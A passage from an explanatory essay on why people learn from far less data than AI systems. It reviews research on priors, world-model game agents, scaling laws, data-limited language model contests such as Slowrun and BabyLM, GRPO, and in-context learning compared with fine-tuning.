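On real English, the benefit was much smaller. The researchers trained both networks on 8.5 million words parents had spoken to their children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network chooses between. The network with the prior scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The prior helped more when data was scarce. With about 270,000 words and a small network, perplexity was 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. The prior also helped with phrases nested inside one another, which resemble the repeating patterns in the formal languages. But the prior was harder to put into a transformer, the type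 of network behind today's language models, than into the older type that McCoy and Griffiths used.

In August 2026, Tarshish and colleagues argued in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."* that even the result on formal languages is weaker than it looks. The original test counted only the 25 most common strings of each language, many of which the network had already seen in training. They tested the network on longer strings from a language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training examples, the network correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 As. Beyond that it predicted the end too early, and training on 100,000 examples raised the limit only to 45. The symbolic program learns the rule itself, so it can handle any number.

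Well and colleagues also found that the network got worse at predicting new strings when training continued past the 6 to 15 passes McCoy and Griffiths used. They conclude that it never had a Bayesian prior, only a good starting point that it was trained too briefly to lose. A good starting point is still a prior in the broad sense of what a learner brings to the data. But it is fragile if more training removes it, whereas people don't forget how to count when they see more examples.

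A prior for language can come from data that doesn't resemble language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained transformers on patterns that a computer generated from random rules. Each pattern is a 12 by 12 grid whose cells can each have one of ten values. At every step, a small random network sets each cell's next value from the current values of that cell and its neighbours. Every sequence follows a different rule, so the transformer can't memorize the answers and has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. The researchers kept only sequences that a standard compression program couldn't shrink to less than half their size, which removed the most predictable patterns.

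The transformers trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They matched the final performance of models without this preparation 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, and ended with 4 to 6 percent lower perplexity. The patterns also worked better as preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. This suggests that the models had learned a general way of finding rules in their input.

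In the largest test, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 98 billion tokens of text. Because the preparation made it learn 1.6 times as fast, it would have needed only about 61 billion to match a model without the preparation. Each token of patterns therefore saved more than 200 tokens of text. That is a large saving per token, but the total saving is still less than a factor of two, while leading language models take in at least 60,000 times as many words as people do. Lee and colleagues have not tested the method at trillions of tokens. The advantage grew as training went on, but the improvement on reasoning tests was modest. With 32 attempts per question, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

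Visual priors can also help with puzzles that are supposed to test abstract reasoning. In the ARC puzzles, the solver has to infer how to turn one coloured grid into another. Most earlier programs read the grids as strings of tokens. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats them as pictures and uses networks with built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape stays the same wherever it appears. Training on shifted and rescaled copies of the grids adds the assumption that position and size usually don't matter. People bring these assumptions to the puzzles without noticing, so comparing people with programs on ARC partly measures how well the programs' priors match human vision. We can't tell from this design how much of the human advantage these priors explain.

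### Learning a game from two hours of play

Other researchers have tried to reduce the practice a program needs without giving it human knowledge of the game. A standard test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a program that does well on it by learning a world model of the game and planning inside it. It works as follows:

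1. One network turns the picture on the screen into a list of numbers that describes the state of the game.
2. A second network takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the points the player will gain. This is the world model.
3. Two more networks estimate which actions look promising and how many points are likely to follow from a given state.
4. Before each move, the program picks up to eight candidate actions and explores their consequences in 16 imagined steps. It starts by testing all the candidates, then drops the weaker ones and uses the remaining steps on the better ones.
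5. It plays the action that looks best and stores what happened.
6. It then takes 256 stored moments from earlier play, plans again from each of them with its latest networks, and trains the networks to match both the new plans and the real outcomes.

The last step lets the program learn much more from each real move. An hour later, it can still learn from a move it made in the first few minutes, when it played badly, because it can work out what it should have done instead.

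With two hours of play per game, EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. After subtracting what random play would earn, its average score was 2.4 times the human one. The median of 1.3 is a better summary, because four games (*Breakout*, *Demon Attack*, *Asterix* and *Boxing*) account for more than 60 percent of the average. In *Breakout*, it did about 14 times as well as people.

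The failures were just as extreme. In *Private Eye* the program scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000. In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored zero. A person sees the road and guesses at once that the chicken should cross it. A program without that prior has to reach the other side by chance before it can learn that doing so earns a point, and planning helps little until then. Machines can learn to play the game, since several older programs in the same comparison scored more than 20.

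EfficientZero V2 shows that a program can learn some games from far less play than earlier deep learning programs needed, without knowing about keys, ladders or monsters. Those earlier programs took tens or hundreds of hours to play competently, according to Tsividis and colleagues. But EfficientZero V2 still used two hours of play, while people can reach a competent level in a few minutes. It also relied on some human knowledge, because its designers chose the type of network and tuned the settings.

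### Learning from recordings

Minecraft is a much harder test. The player starts with nothing in a new, randomly generated world and has to make a series of tools before mining a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the first agent to find diamonds without human data. Every trained copy found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's normal speed.

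Its successor, Dreamer 4, learns without interacting with the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, in three phases. First it learned to predict the next video frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. Next it learned to imitate the players and to recognize when they had completed a task, such as making a pickaxe. Finally it practised inside its own world model and adjusted its behaviour to complete more of these tasks. This resembles the way companies train language models, which first learn from human data and then improve through practice (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

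Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 real games of an hour each. It found diamonds in 0.7 percent of them and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29 percent. An earlier program had learned from about 100 times as much video, also without practising in the game, but rarely got further than making sticks. Dreamer 4 also needed little information about which keys the players had pressed. With this information for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with all of it.

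That last result could matter for robots, since video is plentiful on the web but records of the actions behind it are scarce. It is weaker evidence about learning without human priors, because the recordings show people who already know what to do, and the researchers also gave the agent a list of intermediate tasks in the right order. Experienced players take 20 minutes to find a diamond, but that doesn't include the time they spent learning the game.

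### Does imagined practice count?

Byrnes doesn't think results like these reduce the gap between people and machines. He counts AlphaZero's self-play games when comparing it with people, because mental practice takes up people's waking time too. He would still count those games if somebody proved that AlphaZero needed only 100 real ones to learn the rules. He considers extra imagined practice useful when data is scarce, but thinks this usefulness is irrelevant to the comparison.

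This objection matters a lot for EfficientZero V2. After each real move, it plans again from 256 stored moments, with 16 imagined steps for each, or about 4,100 imagined steps per real one. If an imagined step counts as much as a real one, two hours of play become more than 8,000 hours, which is far more practice than people need for an Atari game.

One reader replied that people might unconsciously run many simulations, much faster than real life. Byrnes finds this implausible but did not have time to explain why. The reader also suggested that people plan in larger units. Someone playing Dubey's game can think "get the key, then open the door", which covers hundreds of keystrokes in two steps. Most world models have to simulate each small action in turn. If the reader is right, people could gain a lot from a little imagined practice, and they would be using a better way of planning that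 machines still mostly lack.

World models have brought machines much closer to people in how much real experience they need, which is what matters to a company with little data. But the steps a machine imagines with its world model also use computation, so they matter when judging whether the brain has a better learning algorithm. Knoche thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that a hugely scaled-up EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. He estimates it would need more than a thousand times the memory of a Tesla's computer.

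### How much of the gap in games comes from priors?

In the smaller of Dubey's games, the agent needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did. When the graphics gave no clues, the ratio fell to about 600. Hiding all the object clues made people 11 times slower in the larger game, but nobody tested people this way in the smaller one. If the effect were the same there, the ratio would be about 120, or about 240 if the agent also needed twice as much practice, as it did when similar things stopped looking alike.

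By this estimate, priors about objects account for a factor of 5 to 11, or roughly one of the three orders of magnitude between people and the agent. Priors probably contribute more than this in total, because the players still knew about gravity, the controls and games in general. Changing gravity or the controls alone made people take about two thirds longer.

EMPA suggests an upper limit on how much of the efficiency gap priors could explain. On half of the games it played, DDQN was more than 1,000 times less efficient than people, while EMPA was nearly always within a factor of ten of human efficiency. If EMPA's built-in assumptions accounted for all of its advantage over DDQN, priors could explain almost the whole gap. But EMPA also explores and plans differently from DDQN and doesn't have to learn to see, so its assumptions account for only part of that advantage.

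On this evidence, priors account for at least one of the three orders of magnitude in the human advantage at learning games, and possibly nearly all of them. Testing a newer program could narrow this range, because the agent in Dubey's experiment used a method from 2017 and today's programs learn from much less play. If a program like EfficientZero V2 could finish the fully disguised game after an hour or two of practice, priors would explain most of the human advantage. If it still needed hundreds of hours, people would have to be learning in a better way.

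## Can current methods learn from less data if given more computation?

World models let an agent replace much of its real play with computation. Language models can also learn from less text if given more computation, and the most obvious of several ways to do this is to make the model bigger. Larger models generally need less text to reach a given error, so people might learn from few words simply because the brain is so large, with 100 trillion or more synapses.

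### How much data can size save?

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their errors. It is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model DeepMind built with its help:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, the average penalty −log *p* per token on text the model has not seen. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results, and Hoffmann's team estimated *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28. The term *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from limited data.

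The formula also gives the most data that size could save. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. Making the model 1 percent larger then means using about 1 percent less text. The size term falls by about 0.34 percent (*a* percent) and the data term rises by about 0.28 percent (*b* percent). At the best balance, the two changes cancel out:

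*a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ

So the size term is *b*/*a* times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ. If the model now grows without limit, the size term vanishes, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text *D*′:

*B*/*D*′ᵇ = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*)

With the 2022 constants, an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less text. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the constants in 2024, which lowers the factor to about 7. The factor doesn't depend on *A*, *B* or *E*, so it is the same for large and small training runs.

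Patel rounds the saving to a factor of ten and points out that other constants would not change the nature of the result. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from models, since they are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient. Knoche attributes more of the gap to the brain's size. Using the rumoured size of Claude Mythos, one of the largest current models, he finds that the brain is about 15 times larger. The Chinchilla formula, with either set of constants, implies that making a well-balanced model 15 times larger would cut the data it needs by a factor of about four. Models train on at least 60,000 times as many words as people encounter, so size explains little of the gap if the formula applies.

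Patel's calculation assumes a model with the best balance between size and data, but many models are trained on much more data than that. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* that developers often train small models on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, instead of the optimal 20 or so, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model that far out of balance, the same formula gives a possible 160- to 200-fold saving in data. The largest models are probably closer to the best balance. If a leading model has 5 trillion parameters, as Patel guesses, and was trained on 100 trillion tokens, it had 20 tokens per parameter.

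A bigger problem is that the formula describes one training recipe, in which a model trains on nearly all of its text only once. It doesn't cover what happens if the model trains on the text fifty times, or if developers train it in another way. "A different curve" might therefore mean either a new kind of learning algorithm or the same networks with a different recipe.

Byrnes accepts that the view of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but he doesn't believe it. He objects that the wiring of the cortex looks nothing like the layers of a transformer and that brains keep learning throughout life. Direct evidence may come fairly soon. A commenter on Knoche's post expects that within three to five years data centres will be able to handle models with a quadrillion parameters, which is more than the number of synapses in the brain.

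### Reading the same text many times

The simplest way to use more computation is to train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on a text up to four times is almost as good as training it on four times as much new text. After that, the benefit of further computation falls quickly, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). Companies have had little reason to reuse text even this much, since new text has usually been the cheaper way to improve a model.

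Kim and colleagues studied how good a model could get from a fixed 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words, if computation were unlimited. They first tuned the standard training method. Between four and eight passes through the text worked best, depending on the model's size, and many more made the model worse at predicting new text. Making the model larger also stopped helping, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The likely cause is overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text, including wording that won't recur in new text. Muennighoff's formula implies that repetition never does harm, but his team left out most of the overfitted models when fitting it.

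The remedy was a much stronger dose of a standard technique. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up, so the model keeps patterns that recur and loses one-off details. For the largest models, the best setting was more than 30 times the usual one. With enough weight decay, bigger models were always better, and their losses fitted a new formula, with *N* in billions of parameters:

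*L* = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02

The exponent is three times the one in the Chinchilla law, so performance improves faster as the model grows, but it also levels off sooner. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the ordinary recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. The formula predicts that an infinitely large model would raise this to only 2.29 times.

This is a fairly direct test of the idea that people learn from few words because their brains are large, since a person encounters about 150 million words while growing up. It suggests that size helps little when a learner has only those words to learn from. But the formula is based on four model sizes, and the brain has about 100,000 times as many synapses as the largest model has parameters.

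### Averaging many models

Training an ensemble, which is a group of models whose predictions are averaged, helped much more than training one bigger model. Kim and colleagues trained each model on the same text, but from a different random starting point and with the text in a different order. They then averaged the scores that the models gave to each possible next token. They cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that explains why ensembles work. In their theory, text often contains several clues to the right answer, and a single model tends to settle on one of them. Different models settle on different clues, so the average uses more of them.

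An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the best result that the formula predicts for a single model of any size. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it performed as well as the ordinary recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Their main result, a 5.17-fold saving in data, is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that the saving would persist with more. When they used the same methods to train an existing model further on mathematical text, the saving was 17.5-fold.

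Ensembles take a lot of computation to use because every model in them has to process every input. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation with distillation, which means training one model to imitate others. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single new model on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model was eight times smaller than the ensemble but kept 83 percent of its advantage over a single model. More surprisingly, a new model trained in the same way on text from a single model of its own size performed much better than that model. The process added no new information about the world, so ordinary training must have left some of the information in the original text unused.

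Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned this line of research into an open contest. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, with almost no limit on computation, and the lowest loss on new text wins. In March 2026 Q Labs reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, or 18 billion in total, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. The models also passed each token through ten of their thirty layers several times, which adds steps of calculation but no parameters.

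In June Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the tenfold saving to 12.9. Their method gets many models out of each training run instead of training each one from scratch:

1. Training runs in short cycles of two passes through the text. Each cycle begins with large adjustments to the parameters, which push the model away from its current solution, and ends with small ones, which let it settle into a new solution. The program then saves a copy.
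2. After the first eight cycles, each copy also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token. These carry more information than the right answer alone. If the text has "couch" and the earlier copy also gave "sofa" a high probability, the new copy learns that the two words are alike.
3. The researchers use a small set of held-out text to decide how much each copy should count in the final average. Copies that are mediocre individually can get a lot of weight if they avoid mistakes that the others make.

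The size of the saving depends on the baseline. Slowrun's baseline is a standard model that reads its text only once. The table shows how the saving grows with the number of passes through the same 100 million tokens. The figures for one and four passes use Slowrun's baseline and losses reported by Mandal and colleagues.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Total passes | Loss | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
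| Standard model | 1 | 4.73 | 1 |
| Slowrun model | 1 | 3.80 | 2.3 |
| Slowrun model | 4 | 3.37 | 4.0 |
| Average of eight separately trained models | 256 | 3.05 | 10 |
| Average of saved copies | 256 | 3.00 | 12 |
| Average of saved copies | 960 | 2.99 | 12.9 |

Better network design and training settings improve data efficiency by a factor of 2.3, and training on the same data four times raises this to 4. The remaining changes contribute another factor of about three. This agrees well with the 3.75 that Kim and colleagues measured, because their baseline was already trained on its text several times.

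The lower loss also made the models better at answering questions. On three multiple-choice tests, the final ensemble did as well on average as a standard model trained on 16 times as much text. It correctly answered 81 percent of one set of science questions (guessing would give 25 percent), 68 percent of questions about using everyday objects (50 percent by guessing) and 49 percent of a set of easy school science questions (25 percent by guessing). This is impressive for an ensemble trained on 75 million words, but a ten-year-old would do better on the school questions.

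### New exercises from old text

A model can train on new versions of a text instead of repeating the original. The Transmitter reports that one of the winning BabyLM entries in 2023 made extra examples by recombining sentences from its small training set, and compares this to a person's internal monologue.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does something similar on a far larger scale. Knoche describes three steps. First, a program searches the training set for pairs of documents on related subjects, such as a news report and an essay about the same election. A model then learns to write one document of each pair when given the other. Finally, this model writes new documents related to existing ones throughout the training set, and the developers mix these into the text for the main training run.

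Ordinary pretraining treats every document separately, so a model gets little direct practice at recognizing that two documents express the same idea. To write a good companion to a document, a model has to work out what the document is about and then approach the subject from another angle. The researchers tested this with models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. These models did better than models trained on repeated text for the same number of tokens. Their improvement in question answering was up to about 60 percent of what 20 times as much original text would have brought. If each doubling of the text helps equally, that is equivalent to having at most about six times as much original text.

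This is some of the best evidence that such methods work beyond small experiments, since a trillion tokens is ten thousand times what Slowrun allows. But the saving is only inferred from test scores. The program that finds related documents also uses a separate model trained on other data, which may add some outside knowledge.

Diffusion language models use the same text but a different training task. A program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from a few to nearly all, and the model has to restore them using the remaining tokens on either side. To generate text, the model starts with a completely hidden passage and fills it in over several rounds. An ordinary model gets the same task each time it trains on a sentence, whereas a diffusion model gets a new one, so it should take longer to overfit. Kim and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Prabhudesai and others and by Ni and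 others, as showing that diffusion helps when data is limited. The benefit depends on training on the text many times, so diffusion also uses more computation to make up for having less data.

### What a child's worth of words teaches a model

The BabyLM competition tests many of these methods on child-sized amounts of English, with limits of 10 million words in its smaller track and 100 million in its larger one. The first two rounds allowed any number of passes through the text, on the grounds that people can return to what they remember. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, so a model in the larger track can process up to a billion words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) says that the competition does not limit computation directly.

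*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the best entries from the first three rounds. In the best 2023 entry, each layer of the network could draw on a mixture of all the earlier layers, not just the one directly before it. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. In 2025, the best model in the smaller track trained more on hard words, because the words it already predicted well were hidden less often. The best model in the larger track used a form of diffusion.

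In the smaller track of the 2026 leaderboard, the top entry averaged 42.25 across nine measures, narrowly ahead of the best entry from any other team, which averaged 41.80. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recorded these scores on 8 September, before the organizers had decided the awards. Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system, developed the top entry. Among other things, it rewrote training passages more compactly and hid more of the nearby words, so that the model had to use information from earlier in the passage.

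#### Grammar

Models need little, if any, more text than people do to learn common grammar. The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. GPT-BERT was right 81 percent of the time after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people agree with the test's answers nearly 90 percent of the time, and the majority view of a group agrees 96 percent of the time. The organizers of the first round reported that the winning entries did better than models trained on trillions of words.

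Ten times as much text raised GPT-BERT's score by only 5 points, so most of this learning happens early. The training task matters more. A model with the older GPT-2 design, which only predicts the next word, scored 75 percent after 100 million words, and GPT-BERT did better with a tenth of the text. Part of GPT-BERT's advantage may have come from its data, though, because the winning version got about a third of its text from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model.

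Models do much worse on rarer constructions. A child learns to turn "the girl who can swim is hungry" into "is the girl who can swim hungry?", although moving the first verb to the front would be a simpler rule. According to Bazin and colleagues, models trained on 10 to 50 million words are barely better than chance at forming such questions, and more text did not help. On a broader test of constructions like these, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Children reach an adult level of grammar by about five, when they have heard roughly 50 million words. This may mean that children have a built-in expectation about sentence structure. Bazin and colleagues take no position on that, saying only that BabyLM has not shown that a learner can do without one.

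#### Knowledge and reasoning

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) shows the difference between grammar and everything else more clearly. It tested four models trained on 100 million words under this year's rules. The table gives the best score among the four.

| What the test measures | Score from guessing (percent) | Best score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Common grammar | 50 | 78 |
| Further grammar and question answering | 50 | 69 |
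| Giving a new concept the right properties | 50 | 58 |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50 | 55 |
| Keeping track of where things are after moves | 20 | 22 |
| Physical common sense | 37.5 | 40 |

The top models in the 10-million-word track have similar weaknesses. In the September comparison by Yang and colleagues, scores ranged from 36 to 41 percent for physical common sense, close to the 37.5 percent that guessing would give, and from 17 to 29 percent for keeping track of objects. If a story puts a key in a drawer and later moves it to a box, these models usually can't tell where the key is, though a toddler often can.

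One reason may be that nearly every sentence gives practice in grammar, while few mention that glass breaks or that a moved key is no longer in the drawer. Children can learn such things by dropping a glass or looking for the key, so the tests that models fail are also the ones where children get the most help from experience other than language. The scores therefore don't establish that children have a better learning algorithm.

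The BabyLM scores also underestimate what a model can learn from this much text. The Slowrun models trained on only 75 million words, yet answered most of the science questions correctly. They were much larger than typical BabyLM entries, used far more computation and learned from web pages, which contain more facts than conversations with toddlers. But the two groups took different tests, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

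#### Does it help to learn like a child?

If children learn quickly because adults give them especially suitable material, models should also benefit from it, but so far they mostly haven't. BabyLM entrants have tried ordering the training text from simple to complex by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, and none of these brought consistent gains. The Transmitter reports one exception from 2024, in which Suchir Salhan and colleagues improved results in several languages by training models to fill in missing nouns and verbs first and other kinds of words later. Letting the model's own predictions determine the order also helps, according to Bazin and colleagues, but that has little to do with how parents talk.

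The evidence is mixed on whether the kind of text matters. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words did equally well on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, but another experiment found that a child-oriented collection worked better than Wikipedia. Adding pictures hasn't helped yet. In 2024 the competition let entrants train on images paired with text, and none of their models beat the simple ones the organizers provided for comparison.

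Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in different ways. Children may respond to things a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking and what that person is looking at. These experiments are evidence against the idea that ordering or simplifying the words explains human learning, at least for learners like current models. They don't test the effect of a parent watching and responding to what a child is doing.

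### What the savings cost

Mandal and colleagues used a great deal of computation to reach their saving of 12.9. Their model made 960 passes through 100 million tokens, so it processed 96 billion tokens in all, about 75 times the 1.29 billion that a standard model would need for the same result. Repeating some of the layers also more than doubled the work per token. Q Labs reports that the contest's first entry, which had a saving of about 3.9 by the same measure, trained for 47 minutes on eight high-end chips and cost about $12. By late April the record had reached a saving of 12, after 68 hours on 32 chips. The later record used roughly 350 times as much chip time for three times the saving.

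An AI company might use this much extra computation if it ran out of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that computation for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3 percent. If the tradeoff between computation and data in Slowrun held for a model like GPT-6 Astra, training it on 13 times less text would take around 10²⁹ FLOP. At fourfold growth, companies would reach that in three to four years, but nobody has tried the full method near this scale.

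The data saving is still small compared with the gap between models and people. Multiplying Slowrun's factor of 12.9 by six for synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, and by the 1.6 that Lee and colleagues gained by first training on computer-generated patterns, would give a total of about 120. This estimate is generous, because the methods probably exploit some of the same unused information. DeepSeek's V4 was trained on 60,000 to 800,000 times as many words as people encounter by age 20, so even a 120-fold saving would leave a gap of 500 to 6,500 times.

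GPT-3 is a fairer comparison than V4, which contains far more knowledge than any one person has. The best Slowrun ensemble is equivalent to a standard model trained on 1.29 billion tokens. It would have to be almost 400 times more data-efficient to match the 500 billion tokens that GPT-3 was trained on.

More computation with the same methods is unlikely to provide that. Between the first Slowrun entry and the April record, each halving of the data needed took about 35 times as much chip time. At that rate, reaching the equivalent of GPT-3's training data would take more than ten trillion times as much computation as the April record. Two contest entries are too few for a reliable extrapolation that far, and new ideas could improve the rate, as they did during the contest. But the estimated total, around 10³⁵ FLOP, is 100,000 times even the extreme estimate of 10³⁰ for a human lifetime of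 learning.

These results support both Knoche, who expects most gains in sample efficiency to require extra computation, and Patel, who thinks making current models larger can't close the gap. More rereading or a larger ensemble alone is unlikely to explain how people learn from so few words. The models in these experiments started from random parameters and had only text to learn from, so the remaining gap could come from people's inherited priors and senses as well as from a better learning algorithm.

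## Do trained models learn new things as quickly as people?

All the models in those contests began with random parameters, and nobody knows how much is already built into a newborn's brain. Comparing people with trained models avoids part of this problem, because pretraining may do for a model what evolution and childhood do for a person. Patel thinks trained models need far more data to learn a new skill than educated adults do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he writes that even a pretrained model needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't.

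### What companies spend on one skill

Patel infers this from the data AI companies buy. For each skill they want a model to have, hundreds of experts or more write sample solutions, grading criteria and explanations of their reasoning. The skills can be very narrow. The data companies Mercor and Surge advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or to draft realistic securities filings.

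The hundreds or thousands of attempts per exercise that Patel mentions come from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek published in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A checker scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
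4. It then adjusts the parameters so that every token in the above-average answers becomes more likely and every token in the below-average ones less likely. Limits on the size of each adjustment stop the model from changing too much at once.

If the model gets two of eight attempts right, its average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

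GRPO needs many attempts because the model learns very little from each one. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, but the checker gives it a single score, which applies equally to all of them. If a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too, and such accidents average out only over many attempts. If every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question in 2024, at which rate a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would learn nothing from the question 94 percent of the time. A student whose teacher underlines the faulty line can learn from one attempt.

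These attempts are mostly a cost in computation, though. The company supplies the exercise and the checker, and the model produces the rest itself, so the number of exercises is a better measure of sample efficiency than the number of attempts. (Byrnes would presumably count the attempts, as he counts AlphaZero's games against itself.)

The number of experts also overstates what a model needs to learn a skill. A company prepares a single model to handle all the requests that millions of customers might make, and it has reason to keep buying data as long as the data helps. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure closer to the actual need, noting that developers can fine-tune a pretrained model for a new task with relatively few examples, but that good generalization often takes hundreds to thousands.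 Most people get fewer worked examples than that.

### Learning from the input instead

Some of Patel's critics reply that fine-tuning is the wrong thing to compare with human learning. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), an online thread crescit_eundo started about the essay, a commenter called orbital-decay argues that the direct equivalent of human learning is in-context learning, which works from a few examples or even one. The commenter says a model can learn a new programming language perfectly well from its input. The commenter admits that the mechanism is crude, but would rather add intermediate steps between pretraining and in-context learning than look for an algorithm that learns complex abstractions from too little data.

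A model loses what it learns this way when the conversation ends, and a conversation can only be so long. Several leading models accept about a million tokens, or 750,000 words. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in that many words in 25 days, which is less time than most people need to settle into a new job.

Models also tend to use long inputs less well than short ones. Lampinen and colleagues included only one in eight documents from their largest collections in a model's input, partly because longer inputs caused interference. But the software developer Simon Willison wrote in September 2026 that, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent difficulties with long inputs.

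### People and models given the same lesson

Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025) taught people and language models the same new facts, an invented ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents by their skill at chess. Learners saw true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein", along with the right answers. Each pair always appeared in the same order. Afterwards the learners judged statements about every pair in both orders. Someone who understands that Lincoln is better than Einstein should also know that Einstein is worse than Lincoln. If Einstein is better than Kennedy, Lincoln must be better than Kennedy too.

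The researchers compared 72 people with three open models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 70 billion parameters. On average, people needed ten rounds of the eight statements to get more than 90 percent right. Fine-tuned models needed 35 rounds, while models that had the statements in their input needed two.

The difference was more important on the final test, where people got 86 to 90 percent right, depending on whether the ranking placed Presley or Einstein higher, and fine-tuned models got 73 to 79 percent. The fine-tuned models still got the original statements all right, but they did no better than guessing on the reversed ones. In-context learning worked better than fine-tuning but still fell short of people, mainly because the models did poorly on rankings that put Presley above Einstein.

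Most people seem to have solved the problem by combining the separate statements into one ranking. Nobody had told them to do this, but 37 of the 54 whose results counted said they had the whole ranking in mind during the test. Those 37 scored about 10 points higher than the others and answered faster. When Han and McClelland gave one of the models the finished ranking in its input, it answered almost perfectly, so it could use the ranking but had not made one itself.

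The comparison somewhat favors people, because the researchers excluded 18 participants who had not learned the original statements, while every fine-tuned model learned them. The speed of fine-tuning also depends on settings the researchers chose. Current models get much more training in reasoning before they answer, so they would probably write out the ranking without being asked, at least while the statements are in their input.

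Lampinen, McClelland and colleagues found a similar contrast in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one test, they fine-tuned it on sentences about fictional celebrities that gave the name before the description. They then gave it a description and asked it to choose the right name from four options. It was almost never right, which is far worse than random guessing, because it tended to choose names that had come after a description in other training sentences. When they instead put all the sentences in its prompt, it was right nearly every time.

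The advantage of in-context learning was smaller when the facts were connected to one another. In another test, the researchers took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because it could infer the answers from related facts. Neither method worked well for categories about which the model had learned only one fact.

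Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by adding text written by the model to the fine-tuning data. They put the training documents in the model's input and had it write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that linked one document to the others. In many of the tests, fine-tuning on the expanded data worked better than in-context learning.

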